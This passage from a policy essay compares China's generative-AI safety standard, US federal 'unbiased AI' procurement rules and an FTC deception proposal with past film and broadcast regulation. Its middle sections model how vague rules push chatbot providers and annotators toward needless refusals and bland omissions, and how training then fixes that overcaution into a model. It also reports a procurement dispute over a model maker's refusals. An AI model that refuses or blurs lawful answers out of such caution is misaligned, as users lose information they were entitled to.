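- anything else that laws and administrative regulations prohibit

The second group covers nine types of discrimination, including by ethnicity, belief, gender, age and health. The third lists five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property and disclosing trade secrets. The fourth lists seven harms to other people, including defamation and breaches of privacy. The last two risks are inaccurate and unreliable content, which mainly concern sensitive services such as medical information. Much of this could appear in an American company's content policy. The political control is concentrated in the first three items of the first group, and to a lesser extent in its last two.

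The "socialist core values" are twelve words that the Communist Party has promoted since 2012, including "democracy", "freedom", "patriotism" and "friendship". Appendix A uses the name for eight prohibitions that closely follow Article 4 of the Interim Measures, and does not define any of the twelve words. Some of the prohibitions work as general principles rather than as forbidden items. A developer can search for the name of a banned organisation, but has to judge whether an accurate paragraph about a famine harms "the national image".

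The appendix carries the label "for reference", but it is hardly optional, since the required test of model output relies on it.

The standard also requires a model to answer every question except those that are obviously extreme or obviously designed to draw out illegal content, which it must refuse. To check this, a provider keeps a bank of questions the model should not refuse, covering China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A chatbot that avoided Chinese politics altogether would therefore fail. Providers have to train their models to discuss the subject acceptably, which gives providers a reason to prefer omission or reframing to refusal when a question isn't obviously extreme. The standard does not specify what an acceptable answer about any particular event would contain.

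A national technical committee on cybersecurity manages the standard, and CSET's translation lists 41 organisations that helped draft it. Of these, 23 are companies, including Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei. Eight are universities. The other ten are state bodies and research institutes, including the national computer emergency response centre and the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security (the police ministry). No consumer group, publisher or news organisation is on the list.

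According to the standard's introduction, generative AI has brought convenience but also many new cybersecurity risks, which make "safety baselines" urgent. Its main concern is services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The standard is meant to support registration and testing, so a provider can use it to learn what the authorities will examine. This makes it more useful to providers than the bare prohibitions in the Interim Measures.

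### The American principles

The Unbiased AI Principles are much shorter. Under the first, "truth-seeking", models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". It also states that developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers, with an exception for judgments that the user asks for or can easily find out about.

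This is the wording in OMB's memorandum. The full phrase in President Trump's executive order is "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The omission makes OMB's version look more even-handed, but agencies still have to follow the order.

Truth-seeking is mostly a positive duty, and neutrality combines a general principle with a ban on a developer practice. Neither includes a list of subjects like China's. The drafters' concerns appear only in the order's explanation of its purpose, which gives the example of an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's founders, when users asked for pictures. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but must not buy ones that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". OMB describes the goal as reliable outputs without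 "harmful ideological biases or social agendas".

### The GSA clause

A principle in an executive order binds a company only once it is written into a contract. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the federal government, began writing the contract language in early 2026. Its clause, 552.239-7001, mainly covers who owns and may use government data. The rules on bias changed substantially between the first public draft and the version in force.

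| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | In force from 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure compliance | Ensure compliance | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Truth-seeking | Close to the order's wording | Same in substance | Kept, in softer words |
| Neutrality | Required, with DEI named as a dogma | Required, without naming DEI | Not required of the contractor |

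The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was stricter than the executive order in one respect. It kept the ban on encoding partisan judgments but dropped the exception for vendors that openly published their political choices.

The same draft barred an AI system from refusing a government request because of its maker's "discretionary policies", though it did not require anyone to retrain a model. Recent events may explain this term. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the government had ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company was in a dispute with the Defense Department, which reportedly demanded to use its model for "all lawful purposes". The term would have given other agencies similar rights by contract.

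GSA removed the ban on refusals in June, after complaints about the draft's breadth. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, call bias the one area where the June version was stricter. A contractor now had to "ensure" compliance, regardless of what was commercially normal. GSA also listed ways in which ideology might enter a system, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts, which explicitly extended the duty to most of the layers that shape a model's answers.

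At the end of September, GSA issued the final text in memorandum RGO-2026-01 as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause covers purchases of language models, chatbots and similar products that process government data, but not a contractor's purely internal use.

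Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, quotes the sentence that replaced the two principles. A contractor must use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model to answer factual questions and to "prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". The new wording keeps the duty to acknowledge uncertainty almost word for word. It drops the requirement to be "truthful" and the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments, and it changes "historical accuracy" to "accuracy".

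Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that contractors must still supply documentation and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although the clause no longer lists them. Contractors no longer promise neutrality, but the government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and, under the final text, suspend its use at any time. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told Will that the shorter version leaves less room for "political weaponization" but still gives officials some room to press a vendor.

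Individual agencies can't ignore the principles either, because the executive order and OMB's memorandum still apply. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, acknowledged that GSA's options are limited while the order stands.

### What companies gain and lose by helping to draft

The best argument for letting companies help write the rules is that they know better than officials which requirements they can meet. The GSA clause supports this argument. OMB's version of the neutrality rule forbids developers from encoding partisan judgments, but GSA placed the duty on the contractor, which may be a reseller that has never trained a model. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports a contractor coalition's objection that such firms generally cannot "guarantee model neutrality". The next version of the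 clause omitted the neutrality duty.

Other requests had similar results. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, had asked GSA to limit the principles to commercially reasonable efforts, and the final clause requires reasonable efforts. The chipmaker Nvidia wanted obligations to "follow the data", and they now pass only to subcontractors that handle government data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists protections added earlier, in June, including an exemption for trade secrets and a chance to correct problems before termination.

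This sequence doesn't prove that companies got the neutrality rule removed. Digital-rights groups had also objected to it in a joint letter, and GSA has credited feedback only in general terms. Some comments also failed. The software company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the clause entirely, but GSA went ahead with it, and the bias rules got tougher after the first round of complaints.

Influence is even harder to trace in the Chinese record, which lists the organisations and individual drafters but not who proposed what. Since the political prohibitions largely repeat the Interim Measures, the companies probably had more say over methods than over forbidden subjects. They may have welcomed the duty to answer ordinary questions, because a chatbot that refuses too much loses users. Companies in the drafting group also learn earlier than competitors outside it how regulators expect them to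 test models.

Technical help can make a code harder to evade as well as easier to follow. The Chinese standard closes an easy loophole by testing unfiltered output, and GSA's June list of training methods had the same practical effect. Engineers are best placed to point out such loopholes, so a company that lends its engineers to a regulator may end up with less freedom than it had under a cruder rule.

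Hollywood's bargain was different because outsiders supplied the moral theory and the studios supplied the authority. The studios gained a single code that might satisfy censors in many places, and they kept some control, since until 1934 a jury of fellow producers settled disputes over individual films. But they gave up the argument Thalberg had made for them, that films merely reflect morals, because they could hardly use it against critics after agreeing in writing that films shape morals.

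Broadcasters' codes could also be profitable. The NAB limited advertising time on its television stations and presented the limits as a service to viewers. In 1979 the Justice Department sued, alleging that the limits restricted the supply of advertising time and so raised its price.

The people a code affects most may have no part in these bargains. Screenwriters did not draft the Production Code, and Chinese chatbot users had no representative among the 41 organisations. GSA let anyone comment, and the digital-rights groups used that opportunity to record their objections. The executive order that GSA was carrying out had no similar consultation beforehand, and its two principles were not open to amendment.

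## Vagueness and over-compliance

A company that had no part in drafting a rule still has to work out which answers it forbids. A rule is vague when a competent reader who knows every relevant fact about an answer still can't tell whether the rule covers it. The Chinese standard's ban on "harming the national image" is vague because two officials could agree on everything in an accurate paragraph about a famine and still disagree about whether it harms the national image.

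Vagueness is easy to confuse with ambiguity and generality. An ambiguous word has separate meanings, and the author can resolve the ambiguity by saying which one applies. For instance, a rule against "sanctioning" a foreign official could forbid either approving of him or penalising him. A general rule covers many cases but can still be clear. A ban on naming any living politician would affect a huge number of answers, but a developer would rarely be unsure which ones.

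In *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012), the US Supreme Court explained that a rule is vague if it is unclear what the authorities would have to prove. A rule can be clear even if a breach is hard to prove.

American courts object to vague rules because they deny people fair notice and invite arbitrary enforcement. People have fair notice when they can find out what a rule forbids before they act. The Supreme Court still quotes a 1926 decision against laws so unclear that people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess" at their meaning. Without a standard to follow, officials can punish speakers they dislike and excuse others. Courts are stricter about both problems when a rule restricts speech, because people who are unsure what it forbids may stay silent.

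### "Sacrilegious" films

In 1950 New York State required a licence for every commercial film showing, and its censors could refuse to license a film that was "sacrilegious". That November they licensed *The Miracle*, an Italian film by Roberto Rossellini about a simple-minded goatherd who believes that the stranger who makes her pregnant is St Joseph. A Manhattan cinema showed it for about eight weeks. Cardinal Francis Spellman condemned the film, and hundreds of letters for and against it reached the Board of Regents, which ran the state's education department. The board then ruled the film sacrilegious and cancelled its licence.

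Catholics who knew their religion well disagreed about the film. The Vatican's film-censorship agency called it "an abominable profanation", but the critic of the Vatican's own newspaper objected to its "carnality" without suggesting it was sacrilegious. New York's highest court nevertheless found "nothing mysterious" about the word "sacrilegious". It held that the law simply protected every religion from contempt, mockery, scorn and ridicule.

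The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952), which brought films under the First Amendment. The majority relied on free speech rather than vagueness alone. It held that a state had no legitimate interest in shielding religions from unwelcome views that was sufficient to justify banning a film in advance. It also described the censor as "adrift upon a boundless sea" of conflicting beliefs, likely to follow the loudest and strongest religious groups.

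Justice Felix Frankfurter, in a separate opinion, would have struck the word down for vagueness. The New York court had relied on a dictionary that defined sacrilege as "violating or profaning anything sacred". Frankfurter pointed out that this only added two more undefined words. In Catholic doctrine the term had a fairly definite meaning, mostly physical injury to sacred things, but New York had applied it to opinions. He observed that a film showing Christ as divine would offend some believers, while one showing him only as a teacher of ethics would offend others.

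Past decisions gave producers no guidance. Of about fifty reported appeals to the Regents, only three concerned sacrilege, and the board had not described the offending material in any of them. Frankfurter added that a court could not properly review a censor's decision because it would have no standard to judge it by.

He expected film companies, with large sums at stake, to avoid whatever they guessed might upset a powerful church. His example was a film of *The Three Musketeers*, from which producers under pressure had removed any sign that Cardinal Richelieu was a clergyman. That example doesn't really support his case against vagueness, because the pressure relied on the Production Code's quite clear rule that clergymen must not be villains. A precise rule can also distort a story if it forbids the wrong thing.

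### Indecency on the air

The FCC first used its power over indecent broadcasts in 1975, after a New York radio station played a 12-minute monologue by the comedian George Carlin at two in the afternoon. Carlin listed the words "you couldn't say on the public airwaves" and then repeated them at length. A father who heard it while driving with his young son complained. The FCC defined indecency as describing sexual or excretory activities or organs in terms "patently offensive" by contemporary community standards for broadcasting, when children were likely to be listening.

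An appeals court found this definition too vague and too broad, because it could cover Shakespeare and parts of the Bible. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by five votes to four. It decided only that the FCC could act against this broadcast, and declined to consider how the definition might affect others. Two of the five justices in the majority accepted the FCC's assurance that it would proceed cautiously.

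For nine years, until 1987, the FCC treated Carlin's seven words as its list of banned words and brought no indecency cases. That year it began judging each broadcast in context instead, but it still excused a single, passing expletive. It ended that exception in 2004, after the singer Bono swore once while accepting a Golden Globe on live television. The FCC's total fines rose from $440,000 in 2003 to $8 million in 2004, and Congress later raised the maximum fine from $32,500 to $325,000.

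Fox had broadcast the singer Cher swearing at a music awards show in 2002 and the television personality Nicole Richie swearing at another in 2003. The FCC applied its new policy to both broadcasts but did not fine Fox. The dispute reached the Supreme Court twice. In *F.C.C. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009), the justices ruled five to four that the change of policy was not "arbitrary" or "capricious" under administrative law. The majority reasoned that the FCC could reasonably predict that excusing single expletives would lead to more of them, and that bleeping had become easier. The Court left the constitutional question to the appeals court in New York.

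That court struck down the whole policy as vague. The Second Circuit's *Fox Television Stations, Inc. v. FCC* (2010) relied largely on the FCC's own rulings, which the judges could not reconcile:

| Material | FCC's finding | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| "Bullshit" in the police drama *NYPD Blue* | Indecent (the FCC later dismissed the complaint on procedural grounds) | "Vulgar, graphic and explicit" |
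| "Dickhead", in the same FCC order | Not indecent | "Not sufficiently vulgar, explicit, or graphic" |
| Repeated expletives in the war film *Saving Private Ryan* | Not indecent | Integral to the film's realism |
| Occasional expletives from musicians in the documentary *The Blues* | Indecent | The documentary could have made its points without them |
| "Bullshitter" in an interview on CBS's *The Early Show* | Indecent, then not indecent | Shocking in a morning interview; then acceptable in a news interview |

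The judges had no reason to think the FCC was suppressing particular opinions. But they found it "hard not to speculate" that its members were more comfortable with a mainstream war film than with a documentary about blues musicians. At the hearing, a judge asked whether the policy would permit a programme warning teenagers about premarital sex. The FCC's lawyer replied, "I suspect it would." The court thought this answer gave too little certainty to a broadcaster risking millions of dollars.

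In 2012 the Supreme Court again ruled on narrower grounds, holding without dissent that Fox had received no fair notice because its broadcasts came before the FCC announced the 2004 policy. Nor had ABC, which had shown about seven seconds of a woman's bare buttocks in *NYPD Blue*. The FCC had fined 45 ABC stations $27,500 each, although it had earlier excused 30 seconds of bare buttocks in another programme as "very brief". The Court also rejected the government's argument that Fox had lost nothing because it paid no fine. The FCC could consider its finding against Fox when setting a later penalty, and the published criticism could damage Fox's reputation with viewers and advertisers.

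The justices vacated the Second Circuit's judgment without deciding whether the 2004 policy was itself too vague. So the Fox litigation firmly establishes that a regulator can't punish people under an interpretation it had not yet announced. The broader conclusion, that a standard based on context can be too vague for anyone to follow, rests on the Second Circuit's persuasive but no longer binding reading of the FCC's record.

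### The same tests applied to language models

"Harming the national image" raises the same difficulty as "sacrilegious", because someone has to decide whose reaction counts. GB/T 45654-2025 does not specify whether the harm must be intentional or whether a true statement can cause it. In CSET's translation, each company has to write its own rules for the annotators, the people who label its training data, and those rules should cover all 31 risks. It must also develop its own criteria for recognising each risk in test answers. Two careful companies may therefore set different limits, and an official who dislikes one company's choice can object to it without contradicting the standard.

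The item covering "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations" is general, but it is only as vague as the laws it refers to. If a law clearly forbids publishing a certain kind of document, the item is equally clear about that document. The practical problem is knowing what is prohibited, since a developer has to find all those laws and work out how rules written for publishers apply to a chatbot. A similar entry in the standard's list of discrimination, "other types of discriminatory content", gives even less guidance because it doesn't refer to any law.

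"Ideological dogmas" is vague largely because people seldom call their own beliefs dogmas. One official might regard the statement that diverse teams make better decisions as a research finding, and another as ideology. OMB's memorandum does not define the phrase, and it omits the executive order's example of DEI, which was the only illustration. The related ban on "intentionally" encoding partisan judgments is clearer in that the government would have to prove the developer's intention, though this may be hard to do. Which judgments count as partisan remains uncertain.

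OMB also requires agencies to give their staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Employees will have different ideas of what counts as dogma, and each agency will have to decide which complaints to pursue. But a vendor should get a chance to correct a violation before it loses the contract, whereas ABC's stations got no such chance before the FCC fined them.

An American vendor that challenged the phrase "ideological dogmas" as too vague would have a harder case than Fox did. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a law that told a federal agency to consider "general standards of decency" when awarding arts grants. The Court reasoned that imprecise wording does less constitutional harm when the government hands out money than when it punishes people. A court could easily extend that reasoning to purchasing. A Chinese provider can't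 bring this kind of challenge, because Chinese courts have no power to strike down national rules as unconstitutional.

### From a vague rule to a needless refusal

Even if officials enforce a vague rule fairly, it may lead companies to withhold lawful answers. For the provider of a chatbot, the argument has five steps:

1. Under a vague rule, the provider cannot be sure whether some answers are forbidden.
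2. Giving a forbidden answer costs the provider more than refusing a question it could lawfully have answered.
3. The provider does whatever it expects to cost less.
4. It therefore refuses some questions whose answers it believes are probably lawful.
5. Many of those answers are in fact lawful, so users lose information that the rule never prohibited.

Some arithmetic shows how strong the effect can be. Let p be the provider's estimate of the probability that an answer breaks the rule. Suppose that a needless refusal costs 1 unit, perhaps in annoyed customers, and that a breach costs 10. The expected cost of answering is then 10p. A refusal is needless only if the answer would have been lawful, so the expected cost of refusing is 1 − p. Refusing is cheaper when

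10p > 1 − p, or p > 1/11

which is about 9 percent. The provider should refuse even when it is 90 percent sure that the answer is lawful. More generally, if a breach costs k times as much as a needless refusal, the threshold is 1/(k + 1).

If a provider receives 100 questions and answering 20 of them would break a rule, a clear rule lets it refuse those 20 and answer the other 80. If the rule is so vague that the provider can only assign each answer a 20 percent chance of breaking it, the provider refuses all 100. It loses 80 units by refusing, but would lose 200 by answering them all. The decision is sensible for the provider, but its calculation leaves out what the 80 lawful answers were worth to the users who lost them, because the provider doesn't bear that loss.

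Higher penalties make the effect stronger even if the rule's wording stays the same. If a television station considered the old maximum fine ten times as bad as needlessly cutting a line of dialogue, it would have cut any line with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being unlawful. When Congress multiplied the maximum by ten, that threshold would have fallen to 1 in 101, so the station would have cut a line it was 98 percent sure was lawful.

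However, vagueness can also lead a provider to break the rule more often. If only five of the 100 answers were forbidden and the provider thought every answer had a 5 percent chance of being a breach, it would give all 100, including the five forbidden ones. A breach also isn't always much worse for the provider than a refusal, because a chatbot that refuses too often loses users to its competitors, and China's standard also limits needless refusals.

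A provider can also evade a question without refusing it. Suppose it can give a bland summary that leaves out the disputed fact. The summary carries no risk, but the provider loses 0.4 units if the omission was needless. It will then prefer the summary to a full answer whenever p is above 0.4/10.4, or about 4 percent. Because a needless omission is a smaller loss than a needless refusal, omission becomes worthwhile at a lower level of doubt. Users are also less likely to notice an omission.

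The Second Circuit listed examples of broadcasters behaving as the argument predicts. Several CBS stations declined to show a documentary about the 11 September 2001 attacks because firefighters swore in it, although it had aired twice without complaint. Stations in Phoenix dropped live coverage of a memorial service for Pat Tillman, a football player who died as a soldier in Afghanistan, because of the language his grieving relatives used. A Vermont station refused to broadcast a political debate because one of the candidates had sworn on air before. Fox chose not to repeat a *That '70s Show* episode about masturbation that neither showed the act nor discussed it in specific terms, and that later won an award for its honest treatment of sexual health.

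These examples came from broadcasters and their supporters during a lawsuit, and the court did not compare them with the number of programmes that went ahead unchanged. They show that over-compliance happened and affected news and politics as well as entertainment, but not how common it was. Some of the caution may also have come from the severity of the 2004 policy rather than its vagueness. The FCC had made it fairly clear that it would presume two particular words indecent, though stations could not predict whether they would get an exception.

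### How training fixes the threshold

A television editor who cuts a programme one week can decide differently the next. A language model's developer makes many of these decisions during training, when annotators label example answers.

Suppose an annotator has to mark answers as "safe" or "unsafe" under the rule about the national image. Her employer's guidelines can't specify exactly where officials would set the limit, so she has to guess. If passing a forbidden answer would get her into ten times as much trouble as rejecting an acceptable one, she will reject any answer she thinks has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being forbidden. She will therefore mark all 100 answers from the earlier example "unsafe", because each has a 20 percent chance of being forbidden.

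The labeller marked each answer as unsafe out of caution, though she thought it was probably acceptable. Her labels don't record that doubt, so the reward model learns to score all such answers as unsafe, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to avoid them routinely.

According to CSET's translation, the Chinese standard requires providers to train annotators in the relevant laws, test them before they start, and have different people label and review the data. These checks should catch careless mistakes, but they can't settle borderline cases, because the reviewer doesn't know where the limit is either. Adding a reviewer may even make the labels more cautious. If two people would each independently pass a borderline answer 70 percent of the time, and the company accepts only answers that both pass, it will accept 49 percent of these answers.

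A developer could reduce this effect by asking annotators how confident they are and training the reward model on those estimates instead of on a yes or no. It could also penalise annotators for rejecting acceptable answers, which would raise their threshold for rejection.

Without such measures, one company's guess can affect far more people than one broadcaster's. American stations each decided whether to air the September 11 documentary, so viewers in some cities could see it while others could not. The labels used to train a model affect everyone who uses it. If the authorities later explain that a certain kind of answer is acceptable, the company may have to retrain the model before users benefit.

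Outside researchers can't easily tell how often this process explains a real model's refusals. They would need to see the annotators' guidelines and labels, and the transparency rules in the Chinese standard don't require providers to publish either.

### The case for general wording

Defenders of general rules can reply that precise lists go out of date and are easy to evade. The FCC gave this reason for abandoning the seven words. A broadcaster could be as offensive as it liked if it avoided them, which the commission thought "made neither legal nor policy sense". Internet users in China have long avoided keyword filters by writing "May 35th" when they mean 4 June, the date of the Tiananmen killings. GB/T 45654-2025 calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which the provider must update at least once a week, evidently because such evasion was expected.

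Lists can also be too strict. If the FCC had banned the seven words in all circumstances, no station could have shown *Saving Private Ryan* uncut before 10 p.m. A filter that blocks every mention of Tiananmen will stop a tourist from finding out when the square is open. General wording lets an official or a well-trained model recognise that these cases are harmless. As the Second Circuit acknowledged, American law has also never required perfect clarity, even in rules about speech.

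The same judges were not persuaded by the argument about evasion. If the FCC could not anticipate what it would consider indecent, they wrote, it could hardly expect broadcasters to do so. This is a good reason not to punish someone for guessing wrong, but a weaker reason to avoid general wording. The judges accepted that context always matters, but wanted the FCC to have recognisable standards for judging it.

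A regulator can develop such standards by publishing its decisions with reasons that help companies predict later ones. The FCC published its decisions, but many of its explanations only repeated the test. For example, it called one word "vulgar, graphic and explicit" and another "not sufficiently vulgar", which didn't help broadcasters predict how it would rule on a third.

A regulator can also reduce over-compliance by making a first mistake less damaging to the provider, even if the rule remains just as vague. If an honest first breach harmed a provider no more than a needless refusal, the threshold would rise from 1/11 to 1/2, and the provider would answer whenever it thought the answer was more likely lawful than not. OMB's preference for correction before termination is a step in this direction, although even a corrected violation may worry a vendor hoping to win its next federal contract.

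## Neutrality and accuracy as legal duties

American officials want language models to be both neutral and accurate. A model can manage both on many questions but not on all of them, and where the two conflict, a lot depends on what "neutral" means. The word has at least four meanings in this debate:

- Equal treatment: the model responds alike to mirrored requests, which differ only in their political direction.
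- Balance: the model gives each side of a dispute space in its answer.
- Abstention: the model takes no position of its own.
- Following the evidence: the model reports what the evidence supports, whichever side that helps.

The differences show up when a model faces a dispute about values and then a settled fact that one party denies.

| Meaning | Should states abolish the death penalty? | Did Joe Biden win the 2020 US presidential election? |
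|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Writes equally good essays for and against | Writes equally good essays that he won and that he lost |
| Balance | Sets out both cases | Gives the denial as much room as the result |
| Abstention | Offers no verdict | Declines to say who won |
| Following the evidence | Reports what research shows about deterrence and cost, which doesn't settle the matter | Answers that he won |

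On the death penalty, a model can come close to meeting all four. It can write essays for and against it, summarise both cases, take no side, and report that a 2012 review by the US National Research Council found no reliable evidence either way on whether executions deter murder.

The 2020 election is a harder case. Biden won 306 electoral votes to Donald Trump's 232, and Trump's side lost nearly all of the more than 60 lawsuits over the result, but Trump and many other Republicans still deny that he lost. An answer that gave both claims equal weight would mislead the user about the evidence, and declining to answer would withhold a simple fact. Whether equal treatment does any harm depends on the request. A debating student may have a good reason to ask for the best case that Trump won, and a model can write one without endorsing it, but it can't write two equally accurate news reports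 that name different winners.

The Unbiased AI Principles require truth-seeking and neutrality without giving either priority. A sensible reading is that accuracy governs questions of fact and neutrality governs questions of value, but someone still has to decide which kind of question a user has asked. Andrew Bailey, the Missouri attorney general who complained about how chatbots ranked presidents on antisemitism, treated the right ranking as a fact. Factual questions that seem settled can also be reopened. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts claiming that the COVID-19 virus was man-made, and it stopped that May, when more scientists and officials were treating a laboratory origin as an open question.

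### The Fairness Doctrine

American broadcasters worked under a legal duty of balance for almost four decades. Before that, the FCC had written in a 1941 licensing decision that "the broadcaster cannot be an advocate", and stations took this as a ban on editorials. In 1949 the FCC let stations argue for their own views as long as they also gave listeners the other side.

The Fairness Doctrine imposed what the U.S. Supreme Court later called a "twofold duty". A station had to give adequate coverage to public issues, and its coverage had to reflect the opposing views accurately. The station chose the issues, the speakers and the format. It did not have to give each side equal time, and it could balance a one-sided programme with another on a different day. If nobody would pay to present the missing view, the station had to provide the time free.

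In practice the FCC enforced the fairness doctrine's requirement to present contrasting views, but almost never its requirement to cover controversial issues. The exception came in 1976, when it ruled that a West Virginia radio station had wrongly ignored strip mining, a major local controversy. Stations could therefore avoid complaints about their coverage by ignoring controversial issues, at little risk.

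The constitutional test came from a 15-minute programme broadcast in November 1964 by WGCB, a Pennsylvania station. In it, the preacher Billy James Hargis attacked the journalist Fred Cook for his book about Barry Goldwater, that year's Republican candidate for president. According to U.S. Supreme Court records, Hargis said, among other things, that Cook had lost a newspaper job. Cook asked for free time to reply, the station refused, and the FCC ordered it to give him the time.

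In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the justices sided with the FCC without dissent. They reasoned as follows:

1. More people want to broadcast than there are frequencies, so the government has to license some and exclude the rest.
2. The people it excludes have as much right to free speech as the people it licenses.
3. A licence therefore gives nobody a constitutional right to keep a frequency to himself.
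4. So the government may require a licensee to share it with other views.

The Court put "the right of the viewers and listeners" above the broadcaster's. The First Amendment Encyclopedia notes that the Court did not explicitly approve every application of the doctrine, although the justices assumed in a 1984 case that it had. Broadcasters had warned that the doctrine would lead stations to drop controversial programmes. The Court thought this speculative, but said it could reconsider if experience proved them right.

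Five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the same Court unanimously struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in newspapers. Florida did not license newspapers, and the *Miami Herald* could publish without anyone else being kept off a frequency. Language models are closer to newspapers in this respect. A few companies dominate the market because training a leading model is very expensive, but the newspaper's opponents made a similar argument about local monopolies and lost. A general duty of balance for chatbots would probably need a better justification than *Red Lion* provides.

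The FCC itself turned against the doctrine in the 1980s. Its *Fairness Report* (1985) concluded that the rule no longer served the public interest and discouraged the coverage it was meant to encourage. The report relied on broadcasters' accounts of programmes they had avoided. These accounts had the same weakness as those in the later indecency cases, because they came from witnesses who wanted the rule gone. The other main reason, as the Pew Research Center explains, was that cable television had made scarcity less of a problem.

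Congress voted in 1987 to write the fairness doctrine into law, but President Reagan vetoed the bill, and the FCC abolished the doctrine that August. According to Magarian (2012), an appeals court upheld the FCC's decision in 1989 by deferring to the agency's view of the public interest, without ruling on the constitutional issue. Two related rules, on personal attacks and political editorials, lasted until 2000. The doctrine therefore ended because the FCC changed its policy, and *Red Lion* remains the Supreme Court's most recent ruling on whether the government could impose it.

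### Radio after repeal

If the broadcasters had been right, controversial programming should have increased once the duty ended. The economists Hazlett and Sosa (1997) tested this on radio in *Chilling the Internet?* and a companion article in the *Journal of Legal Studies*. They theorised that the doctrine worked like a tax on controversy. Suppose an hour of airtime is worth $1,000, and an hour of political argument carries a one-in-five chance that the station will have to give away another hour for a reply. The argument then costs the station an expected $200 extra, plus any lawyers' fees, while an hour of music costs nothing extra.

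They used industry data on each station's format to track the share of stations that specialised in news, talk or public affairs before and after 1987. The trend changed at about the time of repeal. On AM radio, informational formats rose from roughly 7 percent of stations in 1987 to 28 percent in 1995. The increase on FM was much smaller.

This is reasonable evidence that the duty had suppressed some political programming, but the design can't rule out other causes, because every station lost the rule at the same time, leaving none for comparison. Music listeners' move to FM, which left AM stations looking for something else to broadcast, was well advanced by 1980, so it doesn't easily explain a break in 1987. Rush Limbaugh's national talk show, which began in 1988, fits the timing better, though Hazlett and Sosa's defenders can reply that such a one-sided show would have been a bad risk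 for stations under the old rule. According to the Pew Research Center, the number of news and talk stations grew from about 360 in 1990 to more than 1,300 some 17 years later. Growth that long after a legal change is hard to attribute to the change alone.

Public affairs programming on television, by contrast, seemed to decline. The Los Angeles Times' *American TV stations were supposedly being freed* (1989) reported a study by Essential Information, a public-interest research group, which found that commercial stations gave 51 percent less time to issue-oriented public affairs in 1988 than in 1979. But eight of those nine years came before the repeal of the Fairness Doctrine, and the FCC had dropped its other guidelines on television public affairs in 1984. The figure is therefore poor evidence about the doctrine's effect, though it is good evidence that deregulation didn't prevent such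 programmes from declining.

Counting formats also can't show whether listeners heard more than one side. In 2007 the Center for American Progress, a liberal group, reported that 91 percent of weekday political talk on the five largest owners' stations was conservative. Both findings can be correct, since radio may have carried more political speech after 1987 but less of the contrast between views that the doctrine was meant to secure.

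A duty of balance would cost chatbot developers less, since a model can add the other side in a paragraph without using up anything the developer could have sold. The bigger problem for a developer would be the risk that an official judges that paragraph inadequate, which is another reason to have the model decline to discuss the subject.

### The FTC's deception theory

The FTC's 2026 proposal would not require balance. It concerns the difference between what an AI company leads its customers to expect and what it has built. In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 told the agency to explain how the federal ban on deceptive business practices applies when state law requires changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The commissioners approved a nine-page draft by two votes to none and released it on 1 July 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) gives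 a full account of the theory, which has five steps:

1. AI companies represent, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give users the best answer the technology allows.
2. Reasonable customers believe this.
3. A company that deliberately steers a model towards some other aim, without adequate disclosure, makes the belief false.
4. The difference is material, meaning it is likely to affect what customers do.
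5. The company has therefore deceived its customers, whatever its motive.

The FTC relies on advertising for the first step. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) mentions Anthropic's description of its model Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The draft also cites a figure that more than 90 percent of users don't check a model's answers further. The theory doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, including hallucinations (false statements caused by a model's technical limitations). The FTC's example of a violation is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct "historical injustices".

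The draft's other main target is a Colorado law against discrimination in automated decisions, due to take effect in January 2027. Suppose a lender uses a model to rank loan applicants, and the developer, fearing liability in Colorado, adjusts the rankings to narrow a gap between racial groups. If the lender expected the most accurate prediction of who will repay, and nobody told it about the adjustment, the FTC would treat that as deception. Obeying state law would be no defence, and federal law would override a state law that required the deception. Colorado also classifies breaches of its statute as deceptive trade practices, so a developer could conceivably face a deception claim whether or not it made the adjustment.

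A company can avoid liability under this theory by disclosing its aims. A sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough, and the further a model departs from what customers expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice has to be.

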